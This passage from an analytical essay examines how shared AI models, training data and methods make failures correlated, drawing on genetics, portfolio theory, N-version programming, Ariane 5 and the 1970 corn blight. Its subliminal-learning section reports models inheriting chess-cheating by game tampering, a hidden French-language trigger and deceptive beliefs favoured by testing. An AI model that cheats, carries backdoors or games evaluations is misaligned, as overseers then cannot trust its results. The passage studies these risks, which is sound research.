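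Shared training data is a third route, and random drift can occur in it almost exactly as in genetics. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) analyses a simple language model that learns word frequencies from a body of text and then generates new text to replace it. If each generation contains M words, the frequency of a word with share p has variance p(1 − p)/M in the next generation, the same formula as for lineages. A word that makes up a millionth of the text has a 37% chance of disappearing from the next million words. If the new text replaces only half of the old, the variance falls to a quarter. Models that developers train separately on such text all inherit its losses. Riis also proves that the text can keep richer structure if publication rewards quality or correctness.

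Distillation can also transmit traits that nobody can see in the data. In experiments first reported in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, through instructions or fine-tuning. The teacher then produced unrelated material, such as number sequences, code or written reasoning. The researchers filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student on the rest. For comparison, they trained a second student on similar material from a model without the trait. The first student acquired the teacher's favourite animal or tree, and in other experiments its tendency to misbehave, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning.

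Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect but found it uneven. One Qwen student named Donald Trump in 78% of its answers after training on output from a teacher that favored him, compared with 0.06% for the control student. Students named some animals less often after training on output from teachers that favored those animals, and Mistral's Ministral 8B showed almost no effect.

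The original experiments suggested that teacher and student must share a starting model, since a love of owls passed between copies of one base model but not from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. Cloud and colleagues explained this with a mathematical argument that, when two models start with the same parameters, training one to imitate the other's outputs also moves its parameters towards the other's, including those behind unrelated traits. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this dependence, reporting that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

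Later evidence shows that a shared starting point helps a teacher model pass a preference to a student but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the starting parameters, data and architecture of small models separately. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, with a median gain among them of 35 percentage points. When both the starting parameters and the order of the training data differed, 19% of students exceeded every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. These students learned only from numbers the teacher had written. When students instead learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, a method some developers now use, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

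Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect appeared when they trained a small adapter but vanished when they trained all of the model's parameters. It also usually weakened or disappeared when the test instructions differed from the training instructions. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the parameters, but their model had only 160 million, a tiny fraction of the number in current frontier models.

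Some traits that can pass this way matter for safety. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a teacher that cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Students trained only on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the untrained model. Another student partly learned a hidden trigger, answering in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. The students always had weaker versions of the teachers' traits, so a trait might fade over successive distillations unless something reinforced it. A trait might also change as it passes to a student. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), some students' preference for a related trait rose more than their preference for the teacher's own, so testing a student only for its teacher's exact flaw could miss a related one.

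These results count against a rule that would require every firm to use the same base model but let each train its own version. If one firm trained its agent on the output of another's, both agents would share a base model, and hidden traits have passed most strongly through written data under that condition. A flaw that arose in one firm's version could then spread to others, in addition to any flaws they all inherited from the base model.

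### Hanson's argument about human cultures

The economist Robin Hanson thinks humanity has already made a mistake of this kind with its cultures. *Our Big Oops* treats culture as natural selection on behaviour that people copy from one another. To remain adaptive, cultures need enough variety and strong enough selection to keep up with changes in their surroundings and correct drift. Three centuries ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, and war, famine or disease often destroyed those that went wrong. These have since merged into a few hundred national cultures and, at the top, a single global elite culture. Peace and wealth mean cultures now rarely die, while the world economy doubles in less than twenty years.

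Hanson expects technologies and business practices to keep improving quickly, because individual firms can try new ones. The decline Hanson expects is in norms that people can't easily change alone, and the main example is falling fertility. The argument rests on an analogy with biology, which *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises as the claim that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them.

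This "cultural drift" includes random walks away from useful habits, but also a predictable return to older human inclinations and deliberate changes promoted by activists. "Maladaptive" means only that a culture is worse at lasting and spreading, so a maladaptive habit can still make people happier.

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson asks whether human-level AI systems would have the same problem. They would probably face much stronger selection, since people could copy them faster than the economy grew and competition would push their wages down to subsistence. Their variety could increase or decrease. But strict human control might stop them from forming their own cultures, and Hanson counts the continued drift as a neglected downside of AI safety work. *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* is more hopeful that market competition among AI systems could end the drift, provided that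 laws don't tie them to human culture.

Hanson's remedy is therefore very close to what Hendrycks fears. Both expect competition to produce AI systems that are good at spreading, but Hanson thinks this could keep civilisation going, while Hendrycks expects selfish agents. A reader replying to Hanson asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. Hanson's account of drift doesn't answer this question, because he measures success by survival.

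The argument carries over only partly to today's AI models. Selection among them isn't weak, because developers replace models within months and users can switch. Developers can also test and retrain a model, which nobody can do to a culture. But deliberate choice doesn't by itself prevent drift. Hanson blames some cultural drift on people who deliberately changed their cultures for reasons unrelated to survival, and OpenAI's goblins resulted from deliberately rewarding playfulness. The closest match to Hanson's hard-to-change norms is a practice that all developers share, such as a standard training method or test. If it does harm, there is no lineage without it to compare against.

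### Where the genetic model fails

Developers choose models for skill, price, licence or reputation, not at random. The variance formula can still apply to a flaw unrelated to those qualities, because the choice is then effectively random with respect to the flaw. If the flaw affects the results developers look at, they are selecting for or against it. Suppose one of ten equally skilled candidates skips checks, and this raises its expected test score by one standard deviation of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve and the developer picks the highest, the flawed model is chosen about 34% of the time, rather than the 10% expected by chance. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models a similar danger, in which repeated alignment testing makes deceptive beliefs universal because they score well on the test regardless of their real effects.

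In the model, a lost variant also stays lost unless a new mutation restores it. But a developer can restore an old AI system years later from saved parameters, or train a replacement from scratch. A developer who finds a flaw can also try to remove it from every descendant at once, which a cattle breeder cannot do.

Such repairs depend on someone noticing the flaw in time. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The company therefore had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, telling the model to avoid those words. Users and employees had noticed the goblins because they were so odd. An agent that occasionally approves a fraudulent invoice would be much harder to notice.

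## How a shared flaw turns separate failures into one

An inherited flaw does no harm until something triggers it. The damage then depends on how many AI systems encounter the trigger at the same time and how many of them respond in the same way. Suppose the thousand organisations from the opening example each run one AI system, and each system has a 1% chance of failing seriously in any year.

The average is again ten failures, now per year, for both independent systems and exact copies, but shared flaws make the yearly number vary more. The standard deviation is about three if the systems fail independently, and about a hundred if they are exact copies that meet the same conditions and so always fail together.

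The failure correlation ρ describes the cases between fully independent and fully shared failure. When two systems each fail with probability p, the probability that both fail is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 0.01 and ρ at 0.1, that is 0.00109, about eleven times what it would be if the failures were independent. Given that one system has failed this year, the other's chance of failing is nearly 11% rather than 1%.

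The variance of the total number of failures is the sum of each system's own variance, p(1 − p), and the covariances between systems. Each of N systems has N − 1 partners, and each pairing adds ρp(1 − p), so the total is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For a thousand systems with ρ at 0.1, the term in square brackets equals 100.9, so the variance rises from 9.9 to 999 and the standard deviation from about 3 to about 32. The increase is this large because the correlation, which would count as weak in most settings, applies to about half a million pairs of systems.

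| ρ | Average failures a year | Standard deviation | Effective number of independent systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 4.4 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 70.4 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 | 1 |

### The effective number of systems

The last column shows how many independent systems would have the same spread in the share that fails. For n independent systems, the variance of that share is p(1 − p)/n. Dividing the formula above by N² gives the variance for N correlated systems, and the two are equal when

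n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The statistician Leslie Kish popularised this correction for surveys in 1965. Members of one household tend to resemble one another, so interviewing five of them yields less information than interviewing five strangers. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) apply the correction to repeated answers from a single language model and stress that the effective number, n, approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ as N grows. When ρ is 0.1, ten systems are equivalent to about five independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to 9.9. Going from a thousand to a million adds the equivalent of less than 0.1 of an independent system.

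Real populations have families of close relatives, so some pairs are much more alike than others. Bay and Yearick point out that the variance formula still holds if ρ is the average correlation over all pairs. Suppose the thousand organisations use ten unrelated models, with a hundred organisations using each, and all users of a model fail together. The average correlation is then 0.099 and the effective number is ten. If another thousand organisations join and choose among the same ten models, the effective number stays at ten.

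Correcting for correlated errors can sharply reduce the effective size of even a small group. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) calculated in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that ten AI judges marking the same material were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, because their errors had an average correlation of 0.21.

### Why adding investments stops reducing risk

Investors had run into the same limit long before. One investing rule was to spread money over all the securities with the highest expected return, on the theory that the law of large numbers would bring the actual return very close to the expected one. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, rejected the rule because spreading money can't remove all the risk when returns are "too intercorrelated".

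If an investor divides money equally among N securities, each with variance σ² and each pair with correlation ρ, the variance of the portfolio's return is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

The part divided by N is independent risk, such as a factory fire at one company, and it shrinks as the investor adds securities. The part that contains only ρ is common risk, such as a recession, and it does not change. Suppose each security's annual return has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and ρ is 0.3. Holding ten securities reduces the portfolio's standard deviation to 12.2 points, and holding a hundred reduces it to 11.1, but no number of holdings brings it below 10.9. *Markowitz Revisited* (Markowitz, 1976) called this limit the "law of the average covariance".

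Replacing σ² with p(1 − p) in this formula gives the variance of the share of AI systems that fail. Buying from more developers reduces the risk from faults unique to one developer, but not from faults that all developers share, for instance because they trained on the same text.

Markowitz also allowed for an exception in which one security has such a higher return and lower variance than all the others that an investor should hold nothing else. Similarly, an approved AI model could be so much more reliable than its rivals that it is the better choice despite the correlation. To isolate the effect of correlation, one has to compare populations whose members are equally reliable on average.

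### The beta-factor model

Safety engineers often divide a unit's failures into independent ones and shared ones. In the beta-factor model, a fraction β of each unit's failures come from a common cause that disables every unit at once, such as a flood or a maintenance mistake repeated on all of them. The rest occur independently in each unit.

Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, each of which fails to start one time in a thousand, and a tenth of those failures come from a common cause (β = 0.1). The common cause disables both pumps with probability 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. The pumps also fail together by coincidence with probability 0.0009², less than one in a million. The total is about 0.000101, roughly a hundred times the one in a million we would expect if their failures were independent.

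Common causes account for 99% of these joint failures, so making the pumps more reliable in other respects or adding a third pump hardly helps. If their failures were independent, all three pumps would fail together on one occasion in a billion, but in the model they still do so on about one in 10,000.

When failures are rare, β is almost the same number as ρ. In the pump example, ρ is 0.0999. But the beta-factor model also assumes that a common cause disables every unit, which isn't required when using ρ. For larger groups this can be too pessimistic, so risk assessments of nuclear plants mostly use more detailed models with separate parameters for the failure of two units, three units and so on.

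### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Two programs can fail together even if different people wrote them, though the reason is less obvious than when a flood disables two pumps. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. Its early advocates hoped that teams that didn't communicate would produce programs that failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that programs don't necessarily fail independently even when the teams work in perfect isolation.

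Their model starts from all the programs that developers might have written for a task. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the proportion of those programs that would fail on it. If two teams work independently, the probability that both their programs fail on a given x is θ(x)². In use, however, nobody knows which input will come next, so the probability of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs:

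P(both fail) = E(θ²) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

If failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability equal to the squared mean. Since the variance can't be negative, programs from isolated teams fail together at least that often, and they fail independently only if every input is equally difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins. Under one condition each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails, and under another the chance is 0.6. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. But both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6², which is 0.26 rather than 0.25. The excess arises because both coins are tossed under the same condition, even though neither influences the other.

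Larger differences in difficulty have larger effects. Suppose each program has a 0.1 chance of failing on a tenth of inputs and never fails on the rest. Its average failure rate is 0.01, so independence predicts a joint failure rate of 0.0001. The true rate is 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.001, ten times as high. When one program fails, the input must be among the difficult tenth, so the other program's chance of failing is 10%, not 1%. The same average failure rate can be concentrated more or less:

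| Inputs on which programs can fail | Chance of failure on those inputs | Both of two programs fail | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| One in ten | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| One in a hundred | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

In the bottom row, every team gets the same inputs wrong, so programs that share no code fail exactly as copies would. AI models from different developers could come close to this if, for example, they all misread the same unusual date format.

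A second program still helps. In the middle row, a pair in which either program can prevent an accident fails a tenth as often as one program alone. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson also found that combining programs helped on average, even though the programs failed together more often than independence predicts. But it is a mistake to assume that multiplying two programs' failure rates gives the rate at which both fail together. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical case in which the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000 and a majority vote must fail less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but seventeen are needed with the variation in input difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed.

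Majority voting can even make failure more likely. If 60% of possible programs fail on some input, one picked at random has a 60% chance of being wrong. A majority vote of three is wrong 65% of the time, and a vote of twenty-one is wrong 83% of the time. Bay and Yearick describe the same effect in a language model that answers a question repeatedly and returns its most common answer. If the answer it tends to give most often is wrong, more attempts make it more likely to return that answer.

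Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture all this, and the example of one difficult input in ten supports their doubt. If a thousand such programs receive the same input, about a hundred fail when it is difficult and none fail otherwise. A thousand programs under the beta-factor model can have the same average failure rate and the same ρ of 0.09, yet about nine fail on a typical input and all thousand fail on roughly one input in 1,100. The variance of the number of failures is the same in both populations, but only the beta-factor population ever loses much more than a tenth of its programs at once. Hossain and colleagues also found that when errors were concentrated in a small group of their AI judges, measured correlation could fall even as the majority's decisions became less reliable.

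### When different methods have different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams draw from the same population of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If one team uses method A and another uses method B, such as different programming languages or ways of testing, an input may be difficult for one method and easy for the other. The formula becomes

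P(both fail) = (mean difficulty for A × mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose two methods, A and B, each produce programs that fail with probability 0.1 on a tenth of inputs and never otherwise. If the difficult tenth is the same for both methods, a program from A and a program from B fail together on one input in a thousand. If only half of A's difficult inputs are also difficult for B, the rate is half that. If a tenth of them are, the covariance is zero and the programs fail independently. If none are, the covariance is negative and the programs never fail together, which is better than independence.

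How often this happens in practice is uncertain. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between methods in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment, and a negative one in another experiment with a rather contrived set-up. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. But they think two methods will always differ somewhat in what they make difficult, which is enough to reduce joint failures below Eckhardt and Lee's figure if the programs are equally reliable.

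That qualification matters because a different method may be a worse one. Suppose programs from method A behave as before, while programs from method B fail on 20% of the inputs that are difficult for A and on half of all the others. The covariance is negative, since B does better where A does worse. But a program from A and one from B fail together on two inputs in a thousand, twice as often as two programs from A. Pairing a strong AI model with a weak one because their errors look different could likewise cause more joint failures than pairing two strong ones.

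With majority voting, diversity can fail to help even if the methods are equally reliable. Littlewood and colleagues note that one can construct cases where three programs from three different methods do worse under a two-out-of-three vote than three programs from one method, and even cases where three identical copies would do better still. The vote fails whenever at least two programs fail, so spreading errors over more inputs can make it fail more often, by turning a few occasions on which all three programs fail into many on which two do.

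Negative correlation also matters less as the population grows. The variance of the number of failures can't fall below zero, so the average ρ among N systems can't be lower than −1/(N − 1). Two systems can in principle have a correlation of −1, but the average among a thousand can't be below about −0.001. A regulator who wanted a large AI population to fail together less often could at best aim for near independence.

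### Identical models that behave differently

The result for the exact copies at the start of this section depends on the fact that they met the same conditions. Littlewood and colleagues explain that if all copies of a program receive an input that triggers a design fault, they all fail together. In practice, some copies may not receive that input, or the copies may be in different states when they do. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. This arrangement tolerated 82% of software failures, because many faults appeared only in particular states of the machine, and the two machines were seldom in the same state. In another experiment, researchers retried a failed task with a slightly altered input. The same program failed again between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault.

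Randomness also makes AI systems differ. A language model usually picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, so two copies with identical parameters, instructions and input can give different answers. Once Bay and Yearick accounted for a problem's difficulty, they found almost no correlation between one model's repeated attempts at it, so the attempts resembled separate tosses of a coin whose bias depended on the problem.

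Eckhardt and Lee's formula therefore applies to copies of one model too, with θ(x) now the probability that the model fails on x in a single attempt. If the model fails on a tenth of the attempts at a tenth of the inputs, two copies facing the same input have a ρ of only 0.09. If it always fails on one input in a hundred, ρ is 1. Random sampling therefore protects users only against errors that the model makes occasionally. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses the same effective-number formula for repeated judgments by one model, and warns that mixing correct and incorrect answers in the calculation can mislead. Two reasoning models seemed to have much more highly correlated judgments than other models, but the difference vanished when the calculation treated correct and incorrect answers separately.

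People show a similar pattern. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites psychological studies in which averaging one person's estimates helped less than averaging estimates from different people. Averaging one person's estimates helped more when that person reconsidered the question from a different premise. Giving copies of a model different instructions is the closest equivalent, though it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

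Even a flaw that always produces the same error needn't make organisations fail together if their inputs are unrelated. Suppose every organisation runs a model that always approves invoices with a certain defect, and each has an independent 1% chance of receiving one in a year. Their failures are then as independent as the invoices. Joint failure requires a common cause that reaches many organisations, such as a new tax form, a faulty update from the developer or a criminal who sends everyone the same fraudulent invoice.

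An attacker is a special case because he chooses the input. For example, a thousand independently developed systems might each have a 10% chance of failing on the same difficult tenth of inputs, while a thousand copies of one model always fail on the same 1% of inputs. In ordinary use, every system fails 1% of the time. But if an attacker finds a difficult input for each group and sends it to every system in that group, he defeats about a hundred of the independent systems and all thousand copies.

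### When joint failures do more damage

At equal average reliability, the larger variance of a monoculture makes it worse only if damage grows faster than the number of failures. If each failure costs $10,000 however many others occur, the thousand organisations lose an average of $100,000 a year whether they fail one by one or all together.

Suppose damage grows with the square of the number of failures, because each failed system also burdens every other organisation whose system has failed. Average yearly damage is then the variance of the number of failures plus the square of its mean. All three populations average ten failures a year, but their average damage is about 110 units for independent systems, 1,100 when ρ is 0.1 and 10,000 for exact copies. If damage grows more slowly than the number of failures, because the first few do most of the harm, the ranking reverses and exact copies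 do the least damage on average.

One reason damage may grow faster is that recovery depends on other systems still working. Suppose an organisation whose AI system fails loses only one day if it can pass its work to another organisation while it makes repairs. If no system anywhere is working, each organisation needs thirty days to rebuild by hand. With independent systems, the thousand organisations together lose an average of ten days a year, because another system is practically always working. With exact copies, they lose an average of 300 days a year, because all thousand organisations lose thirty days each in the one year in a hundred when the copies fail.

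## What engineering and farming show about deliberate diversity

Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts that separately written programs will fail together more often than they would by chance, but how much more often depends on the task and the programmers. The best-known measurement is in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a hypothetical anti-missile system from the same specification. The program reads a set of radar points, checks fifteen mostly geometrical conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

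The students could consult any book but not one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment, and each got a different 200 so that a common test wouldn't weed out shared mistakes. Nine programs from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine passed. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

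The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, the worst was right on 99% of inputs, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). They did so on 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, when fewer than one such input would be expected under independence. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

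Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer with limited precision. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line but covered only one of the two angles (zero and 180 degrees) at which they do. One program with this fault failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The cosine fault made programs fail together on only eight inputs, so a shared fault doesn't always produce many joint failures. Having teams at universities a continent apart made no obvious difference, since the common faults all turned up at both.

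Advocates of N-version programming objected that the experiment lacked the disciplined development process the method calls for, and that it used students rather than professionals. Knight and Leveson had partly anticipated the second objection by noting that their most experienced real-time programmer's program shared several faults with the others. But the amount of overlap does seem to depend on how people work. According to *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026), later work by Xia Cai and colleagues showed that better training, stable specifications and cleaner procedures can drastically reduce coincident failures.

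Knight and Leveson did not conclude that the method was useless, and their table of joint failures can be used to calculate how much voting would have helped. Three programs picked at random and combined by majority vote fail on about 37 inputs in a million on average, 19 times fewer than a single program. If their failures were independent, they would fail on about one input in a million, an improvement of more than 600 times. Both figures matter for the proposed trade because diversity did reduce failures, but anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk by a factor of more than 30.

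### Programs written by language models

Writing several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as writing one. Language models have made it cheap, so researchers have revisited the old experiments.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) asked five coding tools running 23 different models to write programs from the 1986 specification in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million new inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed, and the average was 387 failures per program. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

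That excess of about four times is smaller than the students' ten, but voting helped much less. On average, a majority vote of three programs failed on 131 inputs, a third as many as a single program, whereas for the students it was a nineteenth. The count of coincidences doesn't show this because an input on which many programs fail counts the same as one on which two fail.

A single geometrical mistake caused most of the failures. One condition tests whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle will contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several tools. Among pairs of failing programs produced with the same tool, 65% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different tools,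 so changing the tool made little difference. The programs from OpenAI's Codex had no failures, so in hindsight a user would have done better with Codex alone than with a mixture.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks, with twelve models and 224 programming problems. They first discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. On average, a remaining program passed every test for its problem 88% of the time, and a majority vote of five programs did so 91% of the time. That gain was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24%. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all.

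If the thousand organisations that each modify an agent differ only in the instructions they give to the same model, their agents may fail together almost as often as exact copies would. Choosing different models helps more, but it can mean choosing worse ones. The best pair of models in the study reached 97%, while the stronger member of that pair reached 98% alone. Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in sixteen different patterns, but most had the same underlying error, so the variety of failures was a poor guide to the number of separate mistakes.

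Most of the twelve models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the stronger ones failed in more distinctive ways. Contest problems are also stated unusually clearly. Nogueira and colleagues infer that ordinary software would show even less independence, since vague requirements give programmers more to misread in the same way.

For a different comparison, Almeida and colleagues collected thousands of programs that people had submitted to a contest website years before language models could write code, and generated thousands more with fourteen models. They then paired the programs, counting a pair as failing only if both programs failed. The table shows how many times less often a pair fails than a single program, given the average failure rate listed for the single programs.

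| Task and average failure rate | Two human programs | Two model programs | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest "3n+1" sequence, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Divisibility of factorials, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Mixed pairs did best on both tasks. In some groups of programs, they failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent, a negative correlation that Littlewood and Miller had shown to be possible. The exact ratios are unreliable, because at such low failure rates one remaining fault can dominate the result. Still, a person working without a language model seems to make mistakes that the models don't, and vice versa. That source of diversity may be shrinking, since many programmers now write code with the same models they would be paired with.

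### Aircraft, reactors and a rocket

For decades, engineers have used diverse software in systems whose failure could kill people. Knight and Leveson describe the system that controls the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310's wings, which runs two different programs on different microprocessors. If the programs' outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects and the crew can land without it. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and any disagreement between them turned the lights red.

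Later airliners extended the idea to the main flight controls. The Airbus A320 has two kinds of flight-control computer, made by different manufacturers and running separately written software. The aircraft can fly with either kind. The Boeing 777 uses a more limited form of diversity. Each of its three primary flight computers contains three different processors, but all run programs compiled from the same source code. This protects against a faulty processor or compiler but not against a mistake in the source code.

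In 1993, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a policy requiring an applicant with a digital protection system to work out what would happen if a common software fault disabled it. If the fault could prevent a safety function, the plant needed another means of protection that was unlikely to have the same fault. The second system could be simpler than the first and could perform a different function, as long as it kept the plant safe.

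The nuclear approach carries over to AI more readily than majority voting does. An organisation whose agent pays invoices could add a fixed program that blocks any payment above a certain amount to a new account. The program can't do the agent's job, but it is unlikely to fail for the same reasons. Voting needs outputs that a computer can compare, such as flap angles, but two agents may write very different letters that are equally good. Both the A310 and the Gothenburg railway had a safe response to disagreement. Delaying an invoice is usually safe, but an agent defending a network against an attack may have no safe way to stop.

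Another difference, which matters more for the trade, is where the diversity lies. Every A310 carries the same two different programs, so an input that makes both fail would do so on every aircraft that received it. In the opening example, each of the thousand organisations has one agent, and the agents differ between organisations. That diversity can prevent all thousand from failing at once, but it doesn't protect any single organisation from its own agent.

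Diversity also costs money and creates new faults. Language models reduce the cost of writing a second version, but someone still has to test it, maintain it and update it when requirements change. Comparing the versions is a particular weakness. Knight and Leveson took their problem from an earlier experiment, in which correct programs seemed to disagree because they did the same calculation in different orders, which changed the rounding. To prevent this, they gave every student a function that treats nearly equal numbers as equal. Forty years later, that function caused failures in the coding agents' programs. Some programs measured an angle from the other side, which is equally valid in exact arithmetic, but the function's tolerance then produced a different answer in borderline cases.

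Engineers who want to avoid these costs can install identical backups, which protect well against random hardware breakdowns. The first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, showed the limits of this approach. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board (1996), the rocket had two inertial reference systems, which track its position and movement, with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. Their design was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4.

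Ariane 5 had a different trajectory, and its horizontal velocity built up much faster. One calculation produced a number too large for the space the software allotted to it. The backup shut down first, and the active unit followed within a tenth of a second for the same reason. The main computer then had nothing to switch to. According to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the rocket veered off course about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, broke up and exploded.

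The calculation served no purpose after lift-off. The first measures in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* are to switch off functions that aren't needed in flight, to test the complete system with realistic data, and to stop sensors from shutting down when they could still send their best estimate. None of these requires a second design. A separately written backup might have kept working, but it might also have contained the same mistake, because the specification for the reference system didn't include Ariane 5's trajectory.

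The closest equivalent in AI is a company that tests a model thoroughly on one kind of work, then moves it to another kind and keeps a second copy in reserve. The second copy helps if a data centre loses power, but not if the new work includes documents that the model always misreads, because it will misread them too.

### The corn blight of 1970

In 1970, American farmers planted many different corn hybrids, but an estimated 85 to 90% of the crop had the same type of cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus. To produce hybrid seed, a company grows two inbred lines side by side and has to stop the seed-bearing line from pollinating itself. Workers used to do this by pulling off the tassels, the male flowers. From the early 1960s, seed companies avoided most of this work by using corn that inherits a cytoplasm, originally from Texas, that prevents it from producing working pollen.

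Texas cytoplasm also made corn highly susceptible to a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight, which had been a minor disease in the United States until then. Don Duvick, chief corn breeder at the seed company Pioneer, told Minnesota Public Radio's *Crop seeds, part 1* (1984) that breeders hadn't known this. As in the hitchhiking described earlier, the weakness spread along with a useful trait, but here breeders could not have separated the two because the same gene causes both.

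There had been warnings. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, reports that the new strain was discovered in the Philippines in 1961 and reached the Corn Belt in 1969. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025) describes a trial of inbred lines that differed genetically only in their cytoplasm. Those with Texas cytoplasm caught a related disease, and the others resisted it. In the spring of 1970, according to AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*, the plant pathologist Art Hooker pointed out that the hybrids were genetically varied because they came from many inbred lines, but still shared one cytoplasm.

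The blight destroyed about 15% of the crop that year, a loss that Bruns puts at $1 billion. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) estimates 16%, or about $8 billion in current terms. If nearly all the damage was to corn with Texas cytoplasm, a little under a fifth of the susceptible crop was lost. Although almost every field shared the flaw that the fungus exploited, not every field failed, because the disease reached some later than others or in weather less favourable to it.

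The epidemic lasted a single season. Seed companies quickly went back to ordinary cytoplasm and to removing tassels by hand. NDSU's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects* says that the replacement hybrids performed less well than the old ones but saved the following year's harvest.

AI buyers could easily end up in the growers' position. A thousand organisations may buy agents from fifty suppliers without knowing that most of those agents run on the same model or were trained on the same generated data. Counting suppliers would be as misleading a guide to diversity as counting hybrids was in 1970. The suppliers' motive is also similar, since building on an existing model saves them a lot of expensive work.

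The fungus needed a growing season to cross the country, and farmers couldn't replant until the next one. A malicious message or faulty update can reach every copy of an AI system within hours, though organisations can also replace software in far less than a year. In both cases, quick replacement requires an alternative that someone has kept in working order. Seed companies still had ordinary cytoplasm and knew how to remove tassels. If a rule leaves only one approved model, there may be no tested substitute when a flaw appears, and staff may no longer know how to do the work without the model.

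### The argument over Windows
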